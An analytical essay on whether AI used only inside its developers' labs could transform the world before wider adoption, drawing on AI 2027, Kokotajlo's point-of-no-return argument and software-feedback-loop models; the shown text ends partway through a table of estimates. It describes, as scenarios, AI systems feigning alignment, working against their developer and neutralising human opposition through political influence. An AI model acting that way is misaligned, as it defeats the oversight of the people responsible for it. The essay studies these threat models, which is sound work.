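# Could AI used only inside its developers' laboratories transform the world before the economy adopts it?

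## What is the dispute about?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also use them. Their engineers write code and run experiments with the models the companies sell, and sometimes with newer, unreleased ones. Suppose one of these companies trained a system far better than anything on sale and used it only for its own projects. Hospitals, banks and ministries would carry on with whatever AI they already had, or with none. The dispute is about whether the company's private use could change the world before the rest of the economy caught up.

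Some forecasters think AI could transform the world while it is still used only inside its developers' laboratories. They hold a pace-first view, that when and how the world changes depends mainly on how fast AI capability improves. Their opponents hold a diffusion-first view, that it depends mainly on how fast people and institutions adopt the technology and reorganize around it. If the pace-first view is right, surveys of how many firms use AI are a poor guide to how much time is left before that change, and a slow-moving civil service protects nobody. If the diffusion-first view is right, slow institutions give everyone years to notice problems and deal with them.

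### Invention, adoption and use inside the laboratory

The usual vocabulary for this argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who borrowed it from the theory of how innovations spread. Invention is the creation of a new method or capability. Innovation turns the invention into a usable product. Diffusion is the social process in which use of the product spreads and organisations, rules and habits change to fit it. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new version of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) is an invention, a better legal research tool built on that model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool en masse.

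In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and later adaptation, when people and institutions change how they do things. It helps to keep "adoption" for a person, team or firm's decision to use a technology, and "diffusion" for the whole process, because the two can run at very different speeds. A firm can adopt a tool in an afternoon, but changes that need many parties to act together can stall for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

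Internal deployment is the use of an AI system by the company that built it, for its own work, whether or not the company ever releases the system. It fits awkwardly into the sequence above because the same firm invents the system, makes the tool and adopts it. There is no sales cycle or procurement office, and the first users know the system's faults better than any customer will. The standard illustration is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company called OpenBrain uses a model named Agent-1 for its AI research and later declines to release the successor, Agent-2. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the immediate team, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies who have infiltrated the company.

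When AI is used only inside its developer's laboratory, one organisation has adopted it and it has spread almost nowhere else. The dispute is about whether that one adopter might be enough to transform the world.

### Two senses of "transformative"

Forecasters usually ask whether AI will be enough to "transform the world", but "transform" covers two quite different outcomes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collected the definitions then in circulation. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, while Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition requires radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power". Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Karnofsky worked, later published a short note just to stress that it meant something far more extreme than people ordinarily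 mean when they call a technology transformative.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI capable of making the economy grow ten times faster. She chose that factor because growth sped up roughly tenfold in the industrial revolution, from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. The world economy now grows at 2 to 3% a year, so the threshold is 20 to 30%. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

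Cotra's definition covers any system that *would* cause that acceleration if its developers sold it in a free market and buyers used it wherever that was profitable. In an earlier interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she similarly described her working proxy as a single model that would bring about the transition if many copies were deployed everywhere. The definition therefore describes what a system could do and leaves open how anyone uses it. Cotra herself pointed out that developers might instead use the system to seek a military advantage, in which case the growth might never appear in the figures. A model on a locked server could be "transformative AI" by her definition while the world economy went on growing at 3%.

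The proviso matters because the question is whether the world is transformed, which requires the growth to happen. A change is transformative in the economic sense, as the term is used here, if it actually raises the economy's growth rate many times over. The claim that AI used only inside laboratories could transform the world is then close to false by definition. Gross world product (GWP) is the world's total output in a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of it, so growth of 25% would mean adding something like a second American economy within twelve months. A few thousand people in a laboratory and their AI system cannot do that while everybody else works as before.

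The claim that AI used only inside its developers' laboratories could transform the world is close to false, but there is one odd exception. A developer might use its AI to run its own factories, mines and robots until it made up a large share of the world economy. Outsiders would buy the goods without using the AI, so growth would rise even though no other firm had adopted it. But this would be wide use of AI under a single owner, and it would require a great deal of construction first. Hardly anyone would describe that as a change that stays inside a laboratory.

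In the strategic sense, a change is "transformative" if it settles who or what controls the future, whatever growth figures show at the time. Dafoe's inclusion of "power" already pointed this way. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites other writers who distinguish economic transformation from AI irreversibly changing power structures or security, for instance through ubiquitous surveillance or autonomous weapons. The most developed version is in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and then led the writing of *AI 2027*. He asks forecasters to date the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects a drawn-out period more than a literal day. It might come when a dangerous system goes into use, when its training ends, or years earlier if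 things have already gone badly wrong because of less advanced systems. It also doesn't require an AI to seize power for itself, and his examples include groups of people who use fairly limited systems and will not listen to warnings.

The second, strategic sense of "transformative" doesn't require wide adoption, so whether AI used only inside laboratories could be transformative in this sense is a factual question. The current dispute is about that question and about how much time would separate such a transformation from any economic one. Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come years before or after growth speeds up, so growth figures are a poor guide to when it arrives.

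I should not be surprised to see people talk past each other on this.

### The two camps

Two publications from April 2025 have come to represent the two views. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the industrial revolution. Its month-by-month scenario is driven by internal deployment, with AI speeding up AI research at one company while most workplaces are only starting to change. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were later. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose that year because they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He accepted that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.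 A missed date would therefore be evidence against the scenario's timing, but only weak evidence against its prediction that the laboratory changes before the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but not quick. In the technology publisher O'Reilly's summary of the thesis, the pace of adoption determines the pace of change, and economic, social and infrastructure factors slow adoption. In September 2025 the two restated their case in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology after the essay. They write that a long causal chain lies between a gain in capability and an effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed", not when it is developed. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the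 system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They add that their forecast of slow change would stand even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

This argument applies less to the company with the locked server than it first seems to. Internal deployment is deployment, so the principle that risks arise at deployment does not by itself rule out a risk that arises inside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their case has two largely separate halves, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic half is about barriers to diffusion. The safety half rests mainly on the argument that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as its makers intend. Hospitals that take twenty years to reorganise are evidence for the economic half, but not about what a laboratory could do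 in the meantime. On that question, the diffusion-first view depends on its other arguments, that external limits also constrain the laboratory and that control is feasible.

### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025 several of the authors attended a workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen revised with Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

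Its first two points bear directly on the question here, and both depend on the term "strong AGI", which means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do on a computer, including learning new tasks and coordinating with others, and can do it faster and more cheaply. The two sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When it automates one part of a job, people move to the parts that remain. The same holds for AI research, where some other part of the process becomes the bottleneck and total progress speeds up, though not dramatically. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side adds that it expects AI to stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, particularly if the last stretch before it is long.

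The second point is that strong AGI, if "developed and deployed" in the next decade, would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor grant this because they don't expect it to happen that soon. They believe nobody will build strong AGI in the laboratory, since building it would take feedback from use in the real world. If it did arrive within the decade, they say, their framework would have failed. The *AI 2027* authors think strong AGI is more likely than not to arrive in that time. In November 2025, their median forecasts for its arrival were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, each later than when *AI 2027* was published in April.

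That second point covers strong AGI that a company builds *and* deploys. A reader could take "deployed" to mean released to the world, which would leave out a company that builds such a system and keeps it to itself. The joint essay comes closest to this case in its last item, where both groups agree that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would obstruct the oversight and coordination that might be needed. They want governments to watch for such gains. This is a real but conditional concession from the diffusion-first side, because Narayanan and Kapoor still expect outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent such gains. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

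### The claim in four steps

With the economic sense set aside, the claim that internal deployment could transform the world comes down to four steps.

1. **Research speeds up inside the laboratory.** AI takes over enough of the work of AI research that progress runs several times faster than it would with people alone. Both camps expect some acceleration. They disagree about whether full automation is near, and about what would follow from it.
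2. **It does so without inputs that only wide use can supply.** If better AI needs data from millions of users, experience of messy real tasks, or the revenue from customers, then the laboratory cannot run far ahead of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection falls here.
3. **The resulting capability gives a few users decisive power.** A large lead in AI has to turn into something that others cannot resist, whether by military, political or other means. The users might be a company or a government, and in the worst case control passes to the AI system itself.
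4. **This happens before others catch up or respond.** If the conversion in step three takes three years and rivals are nine months behind, the lead is gone before it has settled anything. Governments can also step in, provided they know that there is something to respond to.

The pace-first camp's usual argument needs all four steps to hold, which makes it weaker than it seems. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the whole argument would have about a 24% chance. The conclusion could be somewhat more likely than that, because a laboratory could also gain its lead through a much larger stock of chips, without a great speed-up in research. The last two steps could then hold without the first.

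Narayanan and Kapoor warn against seeking a compromise between the two worldviews, since each is a connected causal story and a mixture may be incoherent. That seems right about the worldviews as wholes, but it is less of a worry for the individual steps. Someone can consistently think that AI will soon do most AI research at one company and that the company will find this very hard to turn into power over anyone else.

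## Why might decisive effects come before economic ones?

Forecasters have long argued about the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having limited effects to far exceeding human abilities. Many of them chose to measure it by economic growth. The case for decisive effects coming before economic ones began as an objection to that choice.

### Growth as the yardstick

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted a slow takeoff in a blog post, "Takeoff Speeds". He defined a slow takeoff, as Kokotajlo restates it, as one in which gross world product doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before the start of the first one-year doubling (100%). Christiano also expected output to double over eight years (9% a year) before it doubled over two (41%).

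"Slow takeoff" is a slightly misleading name, because Christiano expected AI to change ordinary life earlier than it would in a fast takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful, and that this weaker AI will already be enough to speed up the economy a great deal. He also took economic output to be a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. If he is right about that, no laboratory could have a decisive effect while the world economy was still growing at 3% a year, because faster growth would have come first.

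World output could in principle double quickly without first doubling more slowly. In an entry for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo describes a case that came close. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. He doesn't count this as an exception, because output did double within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

Smooth progress in AI doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense either. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. As an invented example, suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows at 3%. Total output then grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and over 400% in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins early in the third year,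 after four years in which output rose by only about a quarter. AI improved at a constant rate throughout, but a forecaster who watched only total output would have seen little sign of this until near the end. This example assumes the two parts stay separate. If weak AI also makes the rest of the economy more productive, the growth shows up sooner.

### Two effects and two lags

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo argues more generally that faster growth is an effect of AI capability, and arrives some time after companies have built systems able to produce it. Using growth trends to predict AI is therefore like using temperature trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. The point of no return is also a delayed effect of AI capability, but it may depend on different capabilities than faster growth does, and there is no obvious reason for the two lags to be the same length. Kokotajlo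 puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to come together, who must show that both the capabilities and the lags match.

Suppose, using invented dates, that by 2030 companies can build AI able to raise world growth to 9% a year or more, which is roughly what Kokotajlo means by a noticeable acceleration. Suppose also that AI able to bring about a point of no return follows in 2033.

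| Effect (all dates invented) | Capability exists | Lag in case A | Date in case A | Lag in case B | Date in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 2030 | 8 years | 2038 | 3 years | 2033 |
| Point of no return | 2033 | 2 years | 2035 | 4 years | 2037 |

In case A, firms need eight years to build factories, win permits and retrain staff, while a small group needs two years to turn its systems into lasting control. The point of no return comes three years before the growth, even though the AI that makes it possible arrives three years after the AI that makes the growth possible. In case B, firms take up AI almost as fast as they can buy it and political resistance slows the small group down, so growth comes first by four years. With these capability dates, the point of no return comes first if the lag for growth is more than three years longer than the lag for lasting control.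 In general, the point of no return comes first whenever its capability date plus its lag is earlier than the capability date plus the lag for growth.

The example also shows that the basic argument gives a reason to doubt that the two events will coincide, but no reason to expect either one first. Kokotajlo accepts this and writes that his arguments "aren't conclusive".

He does add an argument that considers two cases. If the strategically important AI skills arrive together, AI goes quickly from being useless for anything important to being good at everything, and growth picks up shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning. If they arrive separately, the skills that matter for growth could come before or after the skills that matter for power. The argument leaves out a middle case, in which the skills arrive separately but economic uses still tend to come first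 because they are easier. Christiano believes more or less this, so the argument gives him no reason to change his mind.

The length of the growth lag is also disputed. Economists who study the steam engine and the electric dynamo have found that such technologies need costly restructuring, and that output can dip while firms pay for it, which favours a long lag. Christiano has answered that AI products will go from design to use far faster than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy a system and raise output in the months or years before a much better version existed. Past technologies alone can't settle the dispute, because it is partly about whether AI resembles them.

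### Routes that don't pass through growth

Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could well come first, and he lists ways it might happen. He gives the most detail on a political or military takeover by an AI system, with three reasons why it might take less time than speeding up the world economy.

The skills needed to succeed in politics or war may be easier for AI to acquire than those needed to automate a large share of all work. AI developers have often been wrong about which abilities would come first.

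Cost may be less of a barrier to decisive effects than to economic ones. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them across the economy, but a political faction needs only one very good adviser. Kokotajlo imagines a system that costs a million dollars a day to run, or $365 million a year. A government or a large company could afford that, though it would be far too expensive as a replacement for an accountant.

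Decisive effects may also take less time than economic ones. A world economic boom needs new products, robots, factories and chip plants, and the firms behind them must compete with established businesses that have already paid their fixed costs. By contrast, Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo grants that many wars last longer, and he suspects that politics is both faster and less predictable than war.

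He thinks an AI system with goals of its own could take over without armies. It would need only to neutralise its opposition, which he described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. If some senior people already believed that the safety methods had worked, the system could support them against the people asking for more safeguards. This would be much easier than conquest, but it becomes harder as more people start to worry about AI, so its plausibility depends on the politics of the time.

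Decisive effects could also come first without any AI misbehaving, if the technology's owners hoard it. In a cold war between great powers, each side might keep most of its best AI research off the market. Growth would stay low even though the technology to speed it up existed, because its owners had other uses for it. They would be giving up a great deal of income, so a state or state-backed company is more likely to do this than a firm that has to pay for its own chips.

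Kokotajlo also describes a burst of research tools, in which a laboratory builds a tool that speeds up research and uses it to build a better one before customers have done much with the original. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool takes four years to show up in growth figures and a new generation arrives every six months. After those four years, eight later generations exist, and one of them may be able to bring about a point of no return very quickly. This is the closest of his routes to the claim about laboratories, and it works only if AI can keep research accelerating in that way.

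Some other entries on his list don't support that claim. He suggests that AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that societies could no longer handle AI risk. That could happen without any rise in growth, but only if millions of people used the tools or read what they produced, so the AI would have spread well beyond laboratories. He also observes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate the world economy. This is a reason to separate destruction from growth, but it doesn't depend on where AI is used. The essay's conclusion, that a point of no return could precede growth, is therefore broader than the claim that AI used only inside laboratories could bring one about.

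### Two scenarios in which the measures disagree

Since he rejects growth as the measure of takeoff, Kokotajlo offers another. He looks at the period leading up to the first major point of no return and lists five things that he would want to know about it:

- whether smaller failures give warning of the larger one
- whether the important AI systems differ from one another
- whether people are widely alarmed
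- whether many projects are at the frontier
- whether the world is already changing in strange and rapid ways

The more of these hold, the slower the takeoff. This definition is deliberately vaguer than Christiano's. He then describes two futures in which takeoff is slow under one definition and fast under the other.

In one scenario, takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's measure. Weaker AI has many profitable uses, many projects compete, small failures have occurred and everyone is alarmed. But new technology takes years to spread far enough to affect world output. Someone then builds a general AI that only appears to share its makers' aims, and it neutralises its opponents in much less time than the economy needs to absorb the earlier inventions. The point of no return passes while economic growth is still ordinary. Soon afterwards, research speeds up sharply and growth jumps from 3% a year to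 300%, with no period of growth around 30% in between. By Christiano's definition, this would be a fast takeoff.

In the other future, a government joins forces with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centres. They produce a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At 2,000 hours a year, one such worker would cost $20 million, so hardly any business can use it. The AI is bad at recognising and handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it is clever enough to neutralise its opposition. The takeoff is fast by Kokotajlo's measure, because one project suddenly reached human-level AI. But it is slow by Christiano's definition, because the high price, the shortage of computing power and the legal restrictions on the system hold back economic growth, and world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

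In both scenarios, the point of no return comes before the growth, but they differ in what outsiders could know. When weaker AI is profitable and widely used, people have seen plenty of it and can prepare, even if economic growth is unremarkable. The scenario with requisitioned computing centres is the better model of a change that starts inside one organisation. However, it would require the state to hand over most of the country's computing power, a decision so large that it would be hard to make unnoticed.

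### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo answers three objections. One is that any measure will be imperfect, and growth is at least concrete. He replies that an imprecise measure of what we care about is better than a precise measure of something else, and that better measures may yet be found. This is reasonable, but forecasters would find it harder to agree on whether the world has passed a point of no return than on whether output has doubled.

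Another objection is that large commercial uses of AI would surely come before any decisive effect, so their absence in 2020 was evidence that AI was not about to transform the world. The objector proposes measuring the market value of AI companies instead of world output. Kokotajlo concedes that this is a significantly better measure. Market value can reflect what investors expect a laboratory to achieve, while output measures only what firms have already produced.

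The remaining objection, which seems the best of the three, is that AI could bring about a point of no return in only a few ways but could be useful in very many, so some of the useful ones should appear first and raise growth a little. Kokotajlo replies that to raise growth noticeably, AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, and that it "doesn't seem crazy" to him that such AI could also do enough to bring about at least one point of no return. His reply supports the possibility but doesn't show that AI would usually master the dangerous combination of tasks early, and his 30% is an illustration rather than an estimate. Much of the argument therefore depends on adoption lags, because AI could automate many tasks in principle long before firms reorganized to use it.

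### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo cites European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to about 1760, and world economic growth picked up substantially only around 1850. Kokotajlo writes that in the year 1000 nobody could have known whether Western or Eastern people and cultures would come to dominate the world. By 1700 the answer was fairly clear, and people outside Europe could do little to change it. Something like a point of no return had passed while world output still seemed to be following its ancient trend.

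That last sentence applies to the world as a whole, but not necessarily to each country. Kokotajlo also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, and a reader there challenged him with population figures. Population tracked output fairly closely in that era. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% a year from 1700 to 1820. These rates are tiny by today's standards, but even 0.14% a year, sustained for five centuries, was fast by earlier standards. On these figures, growth in at least one of the conquering countries was speeding up during the conquests.

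The reader then compared the episode to modern American output doubling in fifteen years and then again in seven, with cautious observers admitting only after the second doubling that something had changed. An attentive observer would have had hints well before that.

Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should pick up in those countries first. He defended the date of 1700 by citing a series for world output in which an observer might have suspected a new era of growth in that year at the earliest. He said the decisive events were already over by then. But he conceded at the end of the exchange that the precedent gave less support than he had thought to the idea that power can shift without a matching change in growth.

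He had already warned in the essay itself against relying heavily on analogies of this kind, because the match is poor and other episodes might fit better. It isn't obvious what would correspond to an AI system that escapes its makers' control. One could equally compare the internet to ocean-going ships and AI to the steam engine, in which case the age of conquest is already under way and the technology companies are the empires. He concludes only that a point of no return before economic growth would be consistent with history.

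A fairly small number of people gained enormous power with European ships, guns and navigation, though most of humanity never adopted them. That makes the episode a decent precedent for narrow use of a technology. But sailors and soldiers used these technologies all over the world for two centuries, so the episode is not a precedent for a technology that changes the world while being used only inside the laboratory that developed it.

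### The order of events in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives dates and figures for such a sequence. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each new system to build the next. The AI Futures Project describes the effect with a multiplier for research speed. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, but excludes progress from adding chips, which the AI Futures Project puts at about half of the total. At a multiplier of 10, overall progress is therefore only about five times its normal speed.

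| Date in the story | Best system inside OpenBrain | Research multiplier | Best OpenBrain system open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Agent-1 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50 | Agent-3-mini, released in July |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only after rival products have caught up with its previous model, and it keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 in-house. In July 2027, as competitors close in again, it sells Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much, but is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Two months later, the company is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human speed. The gap between public and private systems therefore keeps growing, even though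 the public gets a real improvement in July.

In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, an oversight committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, despite evidence that it is working against its developer, OpenBrain. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which OpenBrain starts to use internally in November 2027. By December, senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most of those with access do so for hours every day. According to the scenario, that December was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. The public gets Agent-5 only in 2028, and large-scale construction of robot factories comes after that.

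The story supports the claim about laboratories less clearly than it first appears to. American output is already "ballooning" in December 2027 because of a flood of products designed by Agent-5, and hiring of new programmers had nearly stopped in July. The loss of control and the full economic transformation are months apart in the story, whereas Kokotajlo's essay allowed for years. Agent-5 also wins through influence beyond the data centre, which it gains because powerful people outside the company have adopted it as an adviser. The authors think officials could still have shut it down if it had tried an open coup that month.

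The figures in *AI 2027* are its authors' forecasts rather than evidence, and the authors thought it plausible that the events of 2027 could run up to about five times slower or faster. If they ran five times slower, a year of the story would take five years. Agent-3-mini, or something like it, would then be on sale for much of that time, and businesses and governments would have years to adapt to it and notice what was going on. The order of events in *AI 2027* therefore depends on its speed, just as the order in the invented table depended on the lags.

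### Three adopters

In July 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, answered Narayanan and Kapoor more directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the two Princeton researchers have been studying the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive adopters set the pace and the most cautious hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most still ran on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They concluded that safety concerns hold back adoption wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

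Its example is medicine. Hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but the group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for any institution to approve it. The figure shows that individuals can bypass a slow organisation, but not how often the chatbot changed what a doctor did, which one would need to know to judge its effect on medicine.

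The group argues that only three adopters matter to its scenario: the AI laboratories, the government (above all politicians and their staff) and the military. Other companies get involved too, but the main argument doesn't depend on them. The laboratories come first because their use of AI is supposed to produce the rapid growth in capability. The group thinks they face few of the usual barriers to adoption because regulators supervise them lightly, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using a new model as soon as it works. It concedes that factories and other industrial users face more obstacles, especially where robots are involved.

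This is convincing as far as adoption goes. A laboratory can start using its own model on the day it finishes training, so it would be odd to expect a delay of decades there. But adopting a tool quickly doesn't guarantee large results, since a laboratory can still run short of chips, data or time for experiments. The authors say that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to get past other bottlenecks, such as by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. That may be so, but it assumes that no bottleneck stops the laboratory from reaching superintelligence in the first place. How quickly governments and armed forces would adopt AI is a separate question.

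The two sides also disagree about how to measure use. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor guide to importance. It mentions the suspicion that a White House staffer got the formula for the 2025 tariffs from a chatbot, which would have taken a single session. The government denies this and nobody has proved it, but the hypothetical still shows how use that would barely register in a survey could shape a decision affecting American trade with most of the world's countries. The number of hours matters a lot for economic growth, but power depends more on who is using the AI.

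### What counts as deployment?

Narayanan and Kapoor counter that AI's impact would be slow even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up", in a passage the AI Futures Project quotes from their original essay. They argue that benefits and risks arise mainly when AI is deployed. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had brought readers round to their view, since it had never depended on AI progress stalling.

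How much this proves depends on what "deploying" means. People use the word for releasing a system to outsiders, putting it to any real use, or using it across a whole economy. The definition can matter in practice. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI security institute before deployment, but it then defines deployment as external deployment only, so the British learn nothing about the systems it runs in-house.

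The principle that risks come from deployment is close to a truism if deployment means any real use, because a model that nobody runs can hardly affect anyone. But in that sense OpenBrain deploys Agent-4 on the day its researchers start using it. The evidence that adoption is slow is about hospitals, courts, insurers and regulators, where thousands of separate organisations each have to be persuaded. To conclude that risks come slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor also need the premise that serious effects require many adopters.

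The argument from deployment rests on the premise that AI must be widely used to have large effects. This is true of totals such as world output or unemployment, which a few users cannot shift much, but not of effects that a few users can impose on everyone else. The victim of a cyberattack doesn't have to adopt the attacker's AI, and a country can lose a war to weapons it never bought. Somebody must still use the AI to cause such effects, but its use doesn't have to be widespread.

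Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that the few users who matter are cautious, or that better AI won't give them as much power as the scenario supposes. Both replies are substantial, but they concern particular armies, ministries and companies, and statistics on the average firm's adoption do little to support them. The pace-first camp must concede, in turn, that in its best-known story the laboratory achieves nothing decisive until politicians and generals start taking its system's advice. The story therefore depicts very narrow deployment, to a few hundred powerful people outside the company, each of whom could in principle have refused.

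## Can AI speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips?

*AI 2027* and Kokotajlo's scenario of a burst of research tools both assume that AI can keep accelerating AI research inside one company. The company can copy its models as often as it likes, but it relies on other firms to make its chips and on others to build the factories, data centres and power supply behind them. Forecasters therefore often study an artificial case in which a laboratory hands its research over to AI and gets no more chips after that. If progress still accelerates, the laboratory needs little from the rest of the economy, but if it doesn't, the laboratory's lead depends on what other people build.

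### The software feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) make a detailed case that progress could accelerate. Their scenario starts with AI that can do the work of any remote research employee at a leading AI company. The company runs many copies of this AI to improve AI software, which means everything about an AI system except the hardware: the design of the network, the training method, the data, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools. With better software, the same chips can run more copies, or smarter ones. The enlarged workforce then improves the software again, in a cycle called the software feedback loop.

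Diminishing returns push the other way, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how the two forces compete. Suppose the laboratory's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and every paper represents the same amount of progress. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. Suppose also that each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes six papers, or three months for two researchers. The third takes 18 papers, or four and a half months for four researchers, so each doubling takes longer than the last even though the workforce keeps doubling.

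If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling lasts a month and a half and the third about five weeks. Every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, though nobody knows how far those limits lie above the first AI that can do all AI research. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, which exactly cancels the doubling of the workforce.

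### The condition for acceleration

Economists have a standard formula for this. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

where

- A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves
- F is the amount of effective research effort
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale
- φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress; below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find
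- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, describes how well research splits among many workers; below 1, doubling the effort gives less than double the progress because people duplicate each other's work.

Suppose that AI does all the research, the chips are fixed, and labour is the only input. Twice the efficiency then means twice the researchers, so F rises in proportion to A. The speed of improvement becomes proportional to A^(φ+λ), and the growth rate, which is that speed divided by A, becomes proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). The growth rate rises as the software improves only if φ + λ is greater than 1. As long as φ is below 1, that is the same as

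r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The return to software research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

In Eth and Davidson's version, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 3, that is 63% as long, so if the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even this slowing loop would make one laboratory's software about thirty times as efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson compare that, very roughly, to a year of today's combined software and hardware progress, but starting from AI that can already do all AI research.

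### Estimates of the return

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated, because people have been improving software for decades. The usual method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, introduced estimates of this kind. Eth and Davidson report the paper's central estimates for five fields.

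| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision (recognising images) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), efficiency in the use of data | 1.6 |
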